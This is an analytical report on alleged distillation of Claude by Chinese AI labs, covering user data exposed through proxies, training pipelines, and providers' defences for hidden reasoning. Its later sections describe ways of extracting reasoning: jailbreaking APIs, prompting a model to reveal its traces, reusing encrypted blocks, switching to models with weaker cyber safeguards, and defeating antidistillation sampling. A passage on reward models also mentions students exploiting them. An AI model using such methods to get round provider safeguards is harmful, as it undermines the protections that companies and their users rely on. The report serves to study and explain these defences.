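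Anthropic also makes the more speculative claim that Xiaomi may have launched MiMo-V2-Pro with a free trial to attract foreign programmers and use their sessions to distil Claude. Its evidence is that most of the requests to Claude began just as the trial, which Xiaomi had extended, was ending. The timing is consistent with such a plan, but Xiaomi may instead have run an ordinary promotion and only later thought of a use for the large store of coding sessions it had collected. Xiaomi did not respond to NDTV Profit's request for comment, which was made outside business hours.

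### Why real conversations are valuable

A developer inventing prompts might ask Claude for a function that removes duplicates from a list. A working programmer is more likely to paste in three files and an error message, and mention that yesterday's fix broke the login page. Claude edits the code and runs the tests, two of which fail. The programmer replies that one of those tests is out of date, and Claude tries again.

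The second conversation contains a real problem and evidence of whether the answer worked, the two advantages of a proxy's coding logs. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese grey market sells Claude API access at 90% off* lists repository context and human-verified outputs among the contents of such logs. It also lists complete reasoning chains, which is an overstatement because Anthropic now returns only a summary of Claude's reasoning.

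Requests to a developer's own model also show where that model fails. If MiMo gave a programmer a faulty fix and Claude later solved the same problem, Xiaomi would have both answers and could train MiMo to prefer Claude's. Logs bought from a vendor contain only the teacher model's answer, so the buyer would have to run its own model on the same requests to get a comparison.

In real conversations, people also abandon tasks, change their minds and repeat questions. A transcript may refer to files it does not include, which makes it hard to rerun the code or have the student model attempt the task. That is presumably why Xiaomi asked Claude to reconstruct the environments. Xiaomi also had Claude invent whole conversations, writing both the programmer's part and the model's, so its real sessions evidently did not meet all its needs.

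Invented prompts are better for some purposes. Few ordinary users ask a model to grade thousands of answers against a rubric, as DeepSeek did, and a developer that wants to train a model in one narrow skill may find few relevant examples in other people's logs. Neither Anthropic nor Tom's Hardware reports a test comparing a student model trained on real conversations with one trained on the same amount of invented material. The case for real conversations therefore rests on reasoning about what they contain and on the effort several developers allegedly made to get them.

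### What users exposed

A Kimi user whose request Moonshot relayed did not know which other company would receive it. The request also passed through the proxy service that supplied the accounts, so a message meant only for Moonshot may have reached three companies. By contrast, the Samsung engineers who pasted confidential source code into ChatGPT in 2023, an incident that Tom's Hardware recalls, knew which company they were sending it to.

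Anthropic describes several of these messages. One user, who Anthropic believes was probably affiliated with China's People's Liberation Army, asked Kimi whether a person under surveillance was behaving abnormally. The user loaded data from hundreds of cameras in Chengdu, including some outside military facilities. An engineer building a system for a large state-owned enterprise gave Kimi internal code and live credentials belonging to several major Chinese companies. Anyone who reads a live credential can use it to log in until its owner changes it.

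Some of the requests that DeepSeek relayed came from an employee of a Chinese technology company who was analysing internal documents about the specifications, organisation and strategic aims of the company's main AI programme. In other requests, an IT operator working with data from an agency linked to Russia's Ministry of Defence exposed live credentials for a government database. Engineers working for a Chinese city's police sent requests about a system that uses national ID numbers to compare people's movements with police records.

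Xiaomi's replayed sessions contained names, contact details and company data from hundreds of users, in at least a dozen languages. Many of the sessions had come through routing services that are popular in the United States and Europe. Anthropic says it has no indication that data from people in the US was exposed, although its general summary stresses that Americans commonly use these services.

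Anthropic picked these examples from millions of exchanges and is the only source for them. The cases involving soldiers, police and defence contractors are striking, but they are weak evidence about the typical user, whose session probably contained something closer to Xiaomi's names and email addresses. Anthropic doesn't say that anybody misused the credentials, or whether it warned their owners. Some of the people affected had never used a chatbot, and the person on the Chengdu cameras had no say in where the footage went.

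Anthropic could describe the messages only because its own staff had examined them. On September 19 a social-media account affiliated with China's state television raised privacy concerns about Anthropic itself. The Straits Times' *China state TV affiliate flags Anthropic data and privacy risks* reports the account's claim that Anthropic's privacy policy lets the company share information with US intelligence agencies, without legal procedures, when it considers this necessary. The account is an interested party, and its claim doesn't rebut the allegation of relaying. If the claim is accurate, it makes the relaying more serious for the users, because their data ended up with a company whose policy they had never seen.

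### What users had agreed to

Anthropic is inconsistent about what the users knew. It writes in its general summary that developers rerouted requests without users' knowledge or permission, but in its detailed account of Moonshot it writes "We do not know" whether the company told its customers. It says that DeepSeek's customers were "likely" unaware, and that the technology company with the AI programme was "almost certainly" unaware. The more careful statements are more reliable, because Anthropic can see the requests that reach Claude but not the notices that another company shows its customers.

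Anthropic also says that these practices are probably inconsistent with privacy laws and with the developers' own terms of service, but it quotes neither. The wording of the terms matters because a user who has agreed that Xiaomi may train on their conversations has not necessarily agreed that Xiaomi may send those conversations to an American company through a chain of false accounts. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat research, told NDTV Profit that the same conduct by his company or a competitor would be "a large privacy scandal". Klein is not neutral, but any company would find it hard to defend secretly sending customers' data to a rival.

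China's government has treated the transfer of data separately from the accusation of distillation. Caixin's *Anthropic称中国大模型泄露中国用户数据给其模型用于“蒸馏”训练* (2026) notes the Commerce Ministry's position that American officials' accusations of industrial-scale distillation have no basis in fact or law. Less than two weeks after Anthropic's report, The Information's *China Probes DeepSeek, Moonshot Over Potential Data Leaks to Anthropic* reported that China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, was investigating DeepSeek and Moonshot. The investigation doesn't necessarily contradict the ministry's position, because a company could leak its users' data to Claude without training on Claude's answers.

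Stan (2026), in *China is investigating the AI labs Anthropic named*, writes that the regulator summoned all seven companies in Anthropic's report but soon concentrated on DeepSeek and Moonshot because of the examples in the report. The regulator sent officials to both companies' offices to interview executives and staff, according to The Standard's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI face Beijing's probe over potential data leaks*. Beijing reportedly fears that sensitive military, police and corporate information has reached the United States in breach of its data security laws.

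Anthropic's allegations prompted the investigation, so its existence doesn't confirm them. The investigation could still produce better evidence than any outsider has, because the regulator can question the people who ran the systems and can order a company's products off the market without going to court. As of September 22, the regulator had not decided on any penalty, and neither company had commented publicly.

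## What a student model can learn from harvested conversations

Someone has to turn stored conversations into training data before a model can learn from them. Suppose the developer in Beijing now has a million exchanges in which Claude helped programmers fix failing tests. Probably only a fraction will be worth training on.

### From stored log to training run

Coding logs are repetitive. Most APIs treat each request as new, so a coding agent resends the whole conversation at every step. The last exchange in a 40-step session therefore contains nearly everything in the other 39, which the developer can discard. The developer also compares sessions and drops near-copies, such as answers to prompts that an extraction program wrote from one template.

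The developer then filters out refusals, incomplete answers and answers in which Claude gives its own name. It ought to remove passwords and personal details too, since a model can memorise them and repeat them to later users. If the logs come from a proxy, the filters may still miss answers from other models that the proxy substituted for Claude.

Answers are easiest to check when a program can do it. The developer can compare a maths answer with a known solution, or rerun the tests after a code fix if the log contains enough of the project. A person or another model has to judge an essay or a piece of advice. Automatic checks like these also miss faulty steps that lead to a correct final answer.

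What remains has to go into the student's own chat format, with labels for the programmer's messages, the model's reasoning and answers, and the output of any tools. The developer then trains the student with the text loss described earlier, applied to part of the conversation:

$$L_{\text{chat}} = -\sum_{j} m_j \log p(x_j \mid x_{<j})$$

Here *x* is the sequence of tokens in the whole conversation, and *m* is 1 for tokens that Claude wrote and 0 for all others. Without *m*, the student would also learn to write the programmer's complaints and to make up test results.

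Much of this preparation is easy to automate. In *RECAST*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) published an open-source program that removes stray dialogue, puts final answers into a standard form, checks for duplicates and formatting errors, and writes out chat records ready for SFT. They tried it on a single maths problem and reported no improvement in any student model, so their work is not evidence that the resulting dataset is worth having.

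To measure how much a student model learns from harvested conversations, the developer has to train two copies of it, one with the conversations and one without, and test both on tasks that neither has seen. The difference between their scores is the training gain. Few published experiments include the copy trained without the teacher's data.

### Alibaba's and Zhipu's pipelines

The most detailed public descriptions of real pipelines come from Anthropic's September report. They concern Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models, and Zhipu, which makes the GLM models and trades as Z.ai outside China.

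Alibaba ran the largest campaign Anthropic has measured, with over 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026. Its software added a fixed instruction to each request that made Claude Opus 4.6 or 4.7 write its reasoning in the visible answer. Alibaba saved these transcripts, converted them into supervised fine-tuning (SFT) examples and, according to Anthropic, used them to help train Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7. The requests focused on software engineering, long tasks, agent work and kernel development, which probably means writing the low-level programs that run a model's calculations on a chip. Anthropic doesn't say how many transcripts were kept after filtering, or how much any Qwen model improved.

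Zhipu captured reasoning traces from Opus 4.8 and sent them back to Claude for cleaning before training on them. Over ten days in June, 770,609 exchanges passed through its cleaning program. Anthropic attributes over 3 million exchanges to Zhipu in the same period and says that most of them served to clean distilled text. That would be more than 1.5 million exchanges, so the program accounts for at most about half of the cleaning, and Anthropic doesn't explain the rest. Either way, a large part of Zhipu's traffic cleaned text the company already had and brought in no new reasoning.

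Both companies also used Claude for more than writing examples to imitate. The think tank CNAS (2026) argues that Chinese developers exploit American models' responses at each stage of training. This fits what Anthropic reports about Alibaba and Zhipu, but the evidence of a benefit is much stronger for some stages than others.

### Training on answers

The simplest use of a log is supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on the final answers. The student model learns to correct code from examples that contain a programmer's request, the faulty code and Claude's corrected version, but not the steps Claude took to find the fault.

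In the best-known early test of this approach, *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) trained models with 1.5 to 13 billion weights on up to 150 million tokens, mostly ChatGPT output. Crowd workers rated the models' answers as competitive with ChatGPT's. But on tests of factual knowledge, coding and problem-solving, the imitation models closed little or none of the gap between the base models and ChatGPT, except on tasks that the training data covered heavily. They had learned ChatGPT's fluent, confident style but not its knowledge. Increasing the amount of general imitation data made little difference, while starting from a larger base model helped a great deal.

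This study found real gains on tasks that the data covered well, so it doesn't prove that distillation only copies style, although people still cite it as proof. A company running an extraction campaign can choose which tasks its data covers. Base models have also improved enormously since 2023, and a student that already knows a programming language well may only need to see how a good engineer approaches a repair. Reasoning models have arrived since then too, and they produce a much richer kind of text to imitate.

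### Training on reasoning traces

The reasoning trace for a maths problem can contain several pages of attempts, checks and corrections, even when the final answer is one number. Every token of the trace adds a term to the SFT loss, so the student gets far more to imitate from each problem than it would from the answer alone.

A student model can learn to reason better from surprisingly few problems. In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) selected 1,000 questions with reasoning traces from a Gemini model, when Google still showed them. They trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an open model from Alibaba, on those examples alone. Its score on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition with 30 questions, rose from 27% to 50%. Training on the full pool of 59,000 examples did hardly any better. Interconnects notes that Google soon began hiding Gemini's traces, probably for fear of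 distillation.

A thousand examples are not always enough. When DeepSeek released its R1 model in 2025, it also trained a Qwen model of the same size on about 800,000 examples prepared with R1, some 600,000 of them reasoning problems. That student scored 72.6% on the same competition. The teachers and the starting models differed, so the difference in scores can't be attributed entirely to the extra examples, but the two results suggest that a small, well-chosen set produces a large early gain and that further gains require much more data. Both results concern problems with short, checkable answers, so they don't establish how many transcripts a developer would need to teach a model to work through a large code repository for an hour.

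Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) comes closer to that kind of work. Anthropic took a pretrained Claude, which had learned from general text but not yet been through SFT or RL, and trained it on reasoning from Opus 4.8. It then tested this student on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real issues from open-source software projects. To solve an issue, a model has to change the code so that hidden tests pass. The student solved 80.4% of the issues after training on full traces and 71.8% after training on summaries, a difference of 43 issues.

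The experiment did not include a student trained without either full traces or summaries, so nobody can calculate how much either kind of text improved the model. The fair comparison is with the same model trained on whatever else the developer could have used. If the developer's own data would have brought the model to 70%, full traces would have added 10.4 points and summaries only 1.8. If that data would have brought it only to 40%, full traces would have added 40.4 points and summaries 31.8, so summaries would have provided most of the gain. Testing the pretrained model before any further training would not settle this, because it isn't ready to work as an agent and would probably do badly for that reason alone.

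The student was also a Claude model, so it presumably used the same tokenizer as its teacher and had seen much of the same pretraining data. A student built on Qwen or GLM might benefit less. Anthropic's September report says the company's own research found "significant uplift" from fewer exchanges than the campaigns had harvested, but it doesn't give the numbers or describe the study's design.

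### After reinforcement learning

Developers usually train a model further after SFT, and this can change which data looks best. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, published in November 2026, describes an experiment in which two students, built from the same pretrained model, were trained on one teacher's work on programming and defensive cybersecurity. One student was trained on the teacher's exact reasoning, and the other only on what a customer sees: final responses, summaries of the reasoning, and tool use.

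OKDIARIO's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos* reports that the student with the exact reasoning usually did better after supervised fine-tuning. After additional training, it stayed ahead only when both students could use the largest amount of computation tested, and the other student did better with less. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Strengthens AI Model Safeguards Against Unauthorised Attacks* identifies the additional training as reinforcement learning, but mentions only the amounts of computation at which exact reasoning kept its advantage, which makes the result seem more one-sided than it was.

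*Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result from outside the companies. The researchers trained a Llama model with 3 billion weights on mathematics, using either a teacher's full traces or approximate traces that another model had rebuilt from summaries. The rebuilt traces gave worse results after SFT. After RL the gap almost disappeared, and both students clearly beat a model trained with RL but no distillation. The pattern was the same with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5 mini as teachers. These experiments include the missing baseline of RL without distillation, but only for a small model and only in mathematics.

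SFT and RL work well together because RL can only reinforce correct attempts that the student actually makes. A student that solves a problem once in 50 tries has a 73% chance of at least one success in 64 attempts, and the developer can reward that success. At once in 10,000 tries, the chance is 0.6%, so there is almost never anything to reward. SFT on a teacher's solutions makes the student more likely to try methods it would otherwise hardly ever use, and RL then makes the good ones more reliable. In Javaheri and colleagues' tests, RL alone improved single-attempt accuracy more than distillation did in nearly every case. But distillation did more to increase the number of problems a student could solve given many attempts, and combining the two produced the most accurate models.

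When another model rebuilds the teacher's reasoning, it is also unclear how much the student learned from each of them. Shen, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Teacher Output Preferences from Final Responses for Reasoning Distillation*, used a model with 4 billion weights to write plausible reasoning for answers from GPT-5.6-Luna, an OpenAI model. In single runs, a student with 1.5 billion weights trained on the reasoning and the answers scored 8.93 percentage points higher on school mathematics, and 6.40 points higher on competition problems, than one trained on the answers alone.

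The experiment didn't use Luna's actual reasoning, though. The model that wrote the substitute reasoning had learned to do so from the visible traces of DeepSeek, Kimi, GLM and Qwen. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from those models, so it shouldn't all be counted as ability taken from OpenAI. In tests with teachers whose traces were visible, students often learned more from the substitute than from the real traces. A worked solution at the right level seems to help a small model whether or not it matches the teacher's own reasoning.

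### Better answers with worse reasoning

The worry about style remains. In *Better Accuracies, Worse Reasoning*, Jiang, Peng and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model on a DeepSeek model's explanations of medical exam questions. When they took the student's most common answer from 64 attempts at each question, its accuracy rose from 74.7% to 84.4%. They then had another model judge the factual claims in each step of the student's reasoning. Among the steps the judge could classify, the share containing an error rose from 30.6% before training to 50.3% afterwards, although the teacher's figure was only 17.3%.

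An automatic judge can be wrong about medicine, so the exact percentages deserve little weight. But a clinician who reviewed 150 steps without knowing their origin found the same order, with errors in 27.4% of the student's steps before training, 40.7% of its steps after training and 2.4% of the teacher's. The student's reasoning got worse even on questions it answered correctly both before and after training. A developer that trained its next model only on conversations with correct answers would therefore still pass on many of these errors.

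Accuracy rose mainly because distillation taught the student to choose better among answers it was already giving. For most of the questions it newly got right, the correct option had been its second most common answer before training. This is compatible with Javaheri and colleagues' finding that distillation lets a student solve new problems, because a mathematics problem can require a method the student would never have found, whereas a multiple-choice exam leaves little room for an answer it would never have given.

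Jiang and colleagues found one exception: Mistral-7B, a weaker base model, made fewer reasoning errors after the same training. It had more to learn, and apparently learned some of it from the teacher's explanations. The harm appeared in students that could imitate an expert's explanation but not get every claim in it right, and the researchers did not find it in their mathematics tests. A company that buys coding logs has some protection against this harm because faulty code tends to fail its tests, but a company that buys medical or legal conversations has much less.

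### What SFT cannot easily supply

In a stored conversation, each of Claude's steps follows from its own earlier steps. A student model working alone makes mistakes that Claude would not have made and reaches situations that the logs don't contain. If the student goes wrong in 1% of its steps and never recovers, it completes a 100-step task 37% of the time. If it can repair half of its mistakes, that rises to 61%. A coding agent can gain more from learning to notice and undo bad edits than from making slightly fewer of them.

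Traces help with this to some extent, because when the teacher makes a mistake and corrects it, the trace includes the correction. But to learn from its own mistakes, the student has to write attempts and get feedback on them, as it does in RL and in on-policy distillation, a method in which the teacher assesses text the student has written.

Alibaba's *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) describes a student model that scored 55.0% on the AIME, a mathematics exam, after training on stored answers from larger Qwen models. Further training on its own attempts, guided by the teacher's probabilities, raised the score to 74.4% and took about a tenth of the computation that reinforcement learning needed. Alibaba could do this because it owned the teacher and could see its probabilities. A developer with a file of Claude conversations has neither Claude's probabilities nor its responses to the student's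 errors.

Xiaomi may have been a partial exception, because the sessions it replayed through Claude presumably contained MiMo's own mistakes. Anthropic's description is too general to confirm that Claude corrected them.

The base model also limits what a student can learn. A thousand mathematics traces can't teach a model everything it failed to learn in pretraining, and *s1* worked because Qwen already knew a great deal of mathematics. A student that is weak in a programming language may copy the form of Claude's repair but get the syntax wrong. It may also be too small to do in one step what Claude can, and Claude's explanation will then leave out steps the student needs. Interconnects reports that a better teacher model sometimes produces a worse student, and these missing steps are one reason.

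A student can overtake its teacher despite both limits. Interconnects says that Claude Sonnet was for a time Anthropic's best model, ahead of the larger Opus, and attributes much of this to good internal distillation from Opus. But Anthropic had full access to both models and could also train Sonnet in other ways.

### Grading the student's attempts

A developer can avoid some of these problems by having Claude grade the student's attempts, say 16 answers to each question. The student then learns from its own work, including the bad answers. Claude only has to judge the answers, which is often easier than writing a better one. Code with good tests doesn't need a judge, so the method is most useful for reports, explanations and other work that no program can check.

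Using another model to grade a student model's answers during reinforcement learning requires a steady supply of exchanges, because an interruption would leave expensive computers waiting. With 5,000 questions and 16 attempts at each, one pass takes 80,000 grades. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges in the February report would not have covered two passes, even if all of them had been used for grading. Interconnects considers it extremely unlikely that DeepSeek was using Claude in a live reinforcement learning run, because the company spread its access over so many accounts.

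DeepSeek could instead have collected the grades once and used them to train its own reward model, which predicts the score an answer would get. It would then no longer have needed Claude. But the student might learn to exploit the reward model's weaknesses, for example by writing long answers if the reward model had learned to associate length with quality. The Chinese developers' use of Claude as a grader is fairly well described, but none of the experiments above measures what a student gains from it.

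A developer who wants Claude to grade a student model's answers has to send Claude new requests. Harvested conversations are of little use for this, because any answers that Claude graded in them did not come from the student.

### Writing tasks and cleaning data

Anthropic says that Alibaba used Claude to help build RL environments. These are software settings in which a model can act, such as a copy of a code repository with a bug in it and a program that checks the repair. Zhipu had Claude write tasks, solutions and tests. Such a task is in some respects more useful than an answer, because a student can attempt it hundreds of times, later models can reuse it, and it doesn't tie the student to Claude's way of solving the problem. But a bad test can do lasting damage by rewarding a wrong solution every time the student finds it.

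Before releasing GLM 5.3, Zhipu's researchers combined several of these uses. They turned public data on software vulnerabilities into capture-the-flag challenges, in which the solver must exploit a flaw to find hidden text. They had another American company's leading model solve the challenges, and mostly used Claude Opus 4.6 to grade its responses. Someone who counted only the Claude exchanges would learn little about where GLM's cyber skills came from, because the other model produced the answers.

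Cleaning data may be the most common use. Interconnects describes most distillation as spending many tokens on refining existing data to get a few good ones for training. Zhipu had Claude remove irregularities from reasoning transcripts and score and filter other training data. A cheaper model could do some of this work, perhaps less well. The benefit of using Claude is then the difference between its cleaned dataset and the cheaper model's, which neither Anthropic nor Interconnects quantifies.

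### Dangerous abilities

Anthropic's main safety argument against illicit distillation is that the student model acquires dangerous abilities without the safeguards. Whether the abilities transfer and whether the safeguards are lost are separate claims, and each needs its own evidence.

Anthropic's September report says that distillation can help a model gain dangerous capabilities in biology or cybersecurity even when the harvested exchanges contain little about those subjects. This is plausible, because finding a security flaw takes many of the same skills as finding an ordinary bug, and a student that reasons better can make more use of what it learned about biology in pretraining. But Anthropic doesn't give scores, describe the students or compare them with a model that improved its reasoning by other means. If better general reasoning makes the student more dangerous, RL on mathematics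 and code should have some of the same effect without a teacher.

OpenAI's experiment offers some support for Anthropic's claim. OpenAI trained student models on programming and defensive security, which are legitimate tasks, and then tested them on cyber benchmarks. Because the training data included security work, this is a weaker kind of transfer than Anthropic claims. The experiment also compared two kinds of teacher data, so it shows how much exact reasoning adds but not how much the students gained from their teacher in total.

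Zhipu's behaviour suggests that it did not expect general reasoning to be enough. It built challenges specifically about security and, according to Anthropic, first tried to get the answers from Claude Fable. When Fable's cyber safeguards degraded the results, Zhipu's staff switched to Opus 4.6 and another company's model because they judged those models' safeguards to be weaker. This is evidence that direct training data on dangerous subjects is useful beyond what general reasoning provides, and that refusing to supply it can inconvenience a developer.

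### Missing safeguards

Some of a provider's safeguards are separate programs on its servers that screen requests and answers, and others restrict who can get an account. Distillation can't transfer either kind, because neither is part of the text that the student imitates. The student could learn refusals, because Claude writes those itself, but a developer is likely to delete them as failed examples. A developer that wanted refusals could keep those examples or train its own refusals.

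Yu, Mamidanna and Gorlla (2026), in *What a Distilled Model Inherits From Its Teacher*, tested distillation with the countries reversed, using a Chinese teacher, DeepSeek V4 Flash, and a student from an American family of open models. Across 76 matched pairs of questions, the teacher was 45 points more censored on subjects that are sensitive in China than on subjects that are not. Students trained on its output improved at financial reasoning but stayed as uncensored as the original American model.

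Political censorship differs from a safeguard against bioweapons, but both involve training a model not to answer certain questions. Here the students learned the teacher's skill without picking up its refusals, and they kept the habits they had started with, at least on political questions. A distilled model has whatever safeguards its own developer gives it. The researchers work for CTGT, a company that sells models to financial firms and benefits if customers believe that Chinese teachers are harmless. They also found that a student trained on its own model's output reached the same score in finance, which suggests that not every improvement comes from the teacher.

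In February Anthropic wrote that illicitly distilled models "lack necessary safeguards", as if this followed from the method. In an October post it wrote instead that companies have released such models without proportionally robust safeguards. The later wording is more accurate because it describes a decision by the companies.

Independent evidence supports the October version in at least one case. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* describes a joint test of Moonshot's model by the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Kimi K3 helped with exploit development and offensive cyber operations, and its safeguards did not stop it. It was also much less capable than the leading American models. On a test of exploiting flaws in the Chrome browser, K3 scored 32.2%, while the American models averaged 76.2%. The American models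 gained full control of the target in 20 of 41 tasks, and K3 did so in none.

The institutes had switched off the American models' system-level safeguards to measure what the models could do, so the scores don't measure how readily the public versions would help an attacker. The test also didn't cover how Moonshot had trained K3. A developer that used no one else's outputs could release an equally unguarded model, and Moonshot could have added stronger safeguards to K3 whatever it had trained on. But because K3's weights are public, anyone who runs the model on their own computers can leave out any screening Moonshot applies on its servers.

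## Hiding the model's reasoning

A company that sells a model's answers has to reveal them, but it can hide the reasoning trace, as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all do. As Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) note in *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?*, many providers had already limited access to token probabilities, which soft distillation needs, because of the risk of extraction.

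Providers protect traces in four layers.

| Layer | What the customer receives | What it protects |
|---|---|---|
| Withholding | The answer without the trace | The trace, from anyone who merely buys or stores answers |
| Summary | The answer and a short account of the reasoning | The exact steps, including false starts |
| Encryption | An unreadable block to send back with the next request | The trace while it sits on the customer's computer |
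| Binding | A block that works only in its original setting | The trace, from reuse elsewhere |

Even when a model's reasoning is hidden, a customer can ask the model to write it out as part of the answer, as Alibaba allegedly did with Claude. According to Interconnects, OpenAI accused DeepSeek of getting hidden traces for R1 by jailbreaking the API, or using prompts that got round the model's rules. OKDIARIO reports that OpenAI now trains its models to refuse such requests while still explaining their answers to ordinary users, and runs classifiers that look for extraction.

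### How a protected trace travels

Suppose a programmer asks Claude why a test is failing. The programmer's coding tool sends the question, the relevant code and a list of tools that Claude may use. Claude reasons for several thousand tokens, begins to suspect the function that reads dates, and asks to run one test. The response contains a summary of the reasoning, an encrypted copy of the full reasoning and the request to run the test. The summary and the encrypted text make up a "thinking block", with the encrypted text in a field named "signature", according to Anthropic's *Extended thinking*.

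The test runs on the programmer's computer because the files are there. The coding tool then sends a second request containing the whole conversation so far, including the thinking block, with the test result at the end. Anthropic's servers decrypt the block, and Claude continues from its earlier reasoning. Without the block, Claude would have a record of requesting the test but not of the reasoning behind the request. In a 40-step session, the tool sends the first block back 39 times.

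Anthropic could avoid sending the reasoning back and forth by storing it itself. But Cryptography Engineering's *Let's talk about encrypted reasoning* explains that in many uses of APIs, the customer's software has to carry the transcript from one request to the next. Some customers also have zero-retention arrangements, under which the provider keeps no copy. Encryption lets the provider pass the hidden reasoning through the customer's computer without the customer being able to read it.

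A newer feature reduces the amount of data sent but doesn't remove the need for the block. According to Thomas in *Claude accélère ses longues sessions*, Anthropic began a public test of "message threads" on November 2. With this feature, a program sends the full conversation once and then only the new messages. The thread expires after five minutes without a request, so a programmer who takes a longer break still needs a complete copy of the conversation to continue it.

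Cryptography Engineering reports tests of Anthropic's blocks in which altering part of a block, or replacing it with part of another, was always detectable, but everything around the block could be changed. Tom's Hardware reports in *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign* that operators and researchers recovered some hidden reasoning during 2026 by reusing protected blocks outside their original setting, and that the providers then blocked those methods. OpenAI says nobody broke its encryption, so a stronger cipher would not have helped.

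### What "preserved thinking" checks

Anthropic calls binding "preserved thinking". According to its developer documentation, *Preserved thinking*, the API checks whether the model about to answer can read the block and whether anything before the block has changed. This includes earlier messages, the list of tools and the system prompt, which contains the developer's standing instructions. For some models, the API also checks that the block belongs to the account making the request.

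In the programmer's case, the coding tool has only added a test result at the end, so the block passes and Claude continues. If the tool had also reworded the first instruction, the block would fail. The API would then return an error or drop the block, whichever the developer had chosen. If the model or account can't use a block, the API always drops it, without an error or a charge, and Claude answers without that reasoning.

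Anthropic deliberately made the model check one-sided. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 can read each other's blocks and those of several other models, including Opus 5.5, but no other model can read theirs. This is probably because an attacker could extract hidden reasoning through the least secure model able to read it.

The rule against editing earlier context at first applied only to new API accounts, on Fable 5.1 and the 5.5 versions of Opus, Sonnet and Haiku. On Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, it applies to every API account, according to Anthropic's help page on the rule.

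Binding makes a proxy's logs less valuable, because a developer that buys a stored conversation gets Claude's answers, the summaries and blocks it can't read. The account check can also make a proxy's service worse. When the operator moves a conversation to another account in its pool, Claude may lose its earlier reasoning, and the programmer paying for the service would notice only that Claude had become worse at long tasks.

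### OpenAI's fixes

OpenAI made similar changes in GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol. IT之家's *OpenAI 公布反蒸馏防护进展* reports that if someone rewrites an earlier message, the API discards the reasoning that came after it. OpenAI also limits the reuse of reasoning across conversations, models and organisations, and older models with weaker protections can't read the new models' reasoning. After a campaign against its models in July 2026, OpenAI closed a path that could have let someone with a copy of another user's encrypted reasoning read it. It also began holding back streamed text that might contain hidden reasoning.

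In September, OpenAI had not yet brought partner-hosted versions of its models up to the same standard, Tom's Hardware reported. A model's protection can depend on where a customer buys it.

OpenAI tested the changes with six attacker models, which ran automated attacks and adapted them to the target model's responses. Attempts to recover reasoning from an earlier request succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards, and 0.2% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra. For reasoning from the current request, the success rate fell from 22.9% to 0.9%.

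An attacker can use whichever method works best, and the best method's success rate fell 60-fold, from 54.0% to 0.9%. That is a smaller improvement than the 270-fold fall from 54.0% to 0.2%. If each success yields one complete trace, collecting 1,000 of them, the number used in *s1*, would have taken about 1,850 attempts before and would take about 111,000 now. That is very few requests compared with Alibaba's alleged campaign, but an attacker would have difficulty making that many obvious extraction attempts before OpenAI closed the accounts.

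### Anthropic's estimate of 90 to 99%

On October 12, Anthropic wrote that early evidence suggested its new methods had cut the data harvested by distillers by around 90 to 99%. According to the Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*, this figure refers to reasoning tokens, and the number extracted was "10 to 100 times lower" than before. Anthropic said its changes made it harder to probe Claude's reasoning repeatedly through proxy networks.

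A distiller that used to collect 200,000 traces a month (an invented figure) would now get 20,000 at one end of that range and 2,000 at the other. Even 2,000 would be enough for a dataset the size of *s1*'s, though not for one the size of DeepSeek's.

Reasoning tokens can fall without an equal fall in distillation. A developer that switches from collecting Claude's hidden reasoning to saving its finished code no longer adds to Anthropic's count, and neither does one that moves to another provider's model. The estimate also doesn't measure how well student models perform. A small, well-chosen set of traces can produce much of the improvement, so a developer that loses 90% of its traces may lose much less than 90% of its training gain, provided it can still choose good ones.

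Anthropic can count only the extraction it detects. Suppose distillers took 100 million reasoning tokens a month before the change and Anthropic detected 90 million, and that afterwards they took 25 million and it detected 5 million. Measured extraction would fall by 94%, but actual extraction would fall by only 75%. It is plausible that measurements overstate the fall in this way, because the operators who continue after a crackdown tend to be the hardest to detect.

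The error is probably not enormous, because preserved thinking checks requests whether or not anyone has recognised them as extraction. It should therefore also have reduced the extraction that Anthropic misses, but the exemption for older accounts weakened this effect at the time of Anthropic's estimate.

Anthropic describes its safeguards as roughly as robust as those that prevent Claude from helping to build bioweapons, but admits that no one has yet made a highly sophisticated, persistent attempt to defeat the new measures. The 90 to 99% figure is therefore an early measurement.

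Some evidence from China is consistent with Anthropic's estimate. In November the technology publication 36Kr quoted a researcher at a large Chinese technology company who said getting usable training data, which used to take one attempt, might now take ten, and that the team then had to filter and clean the results. That would be a 90% fall in the yield of each attempt, at the low end of Anthropic's range. A developer could make up for it with ten times as many attempts if it could afford them. Another person in the industry thought the defences might affect Chinese models more than chip restrictions do. These sources had little reason to flatter American companies, but they are anonymous. 36Kr's article has also since disappeared, so the quotations survive second-hand in reports such as unwire.hk's *美國 AI 加強反蒸餾 研究* (2026).

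### Specifying the attacker

Percentages like these depend on what the attacker can do. Libon and colleagues argue that any claim about a defence should specify the attacker's query budget (how many requests it can make), data budget (how many different prompts it has) and interface profile (what the interface lets it send and receive), which they write as a triple (*Q*, *D*, *P*).

To show why this matters, they tested antidistillation sampling, in which the provider changes the teacher model's choice of words so that a student model trained on them learns less. Earlier researchers had found that one setting reduced the teacher's accuracy by about 20% and the student's by about 40%, but they had assumed that an attacker asks each question once and trains on whatever comes back.

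Libon and colleagues used the same 5,231 school mathematics problems and the same models, but tested a slightly more active attacker. Deleting repeated passages from the answers, which requires no extra requests, recovered much of the lost accuracy. With twice as many requests as problems, the attacker almost cancelled the defence at its three mildest settings. Letting the attacker choose the first word of each answer added about five percentage points more. Some APIs allow this, but Anthropic removed the feature from Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 onwards.

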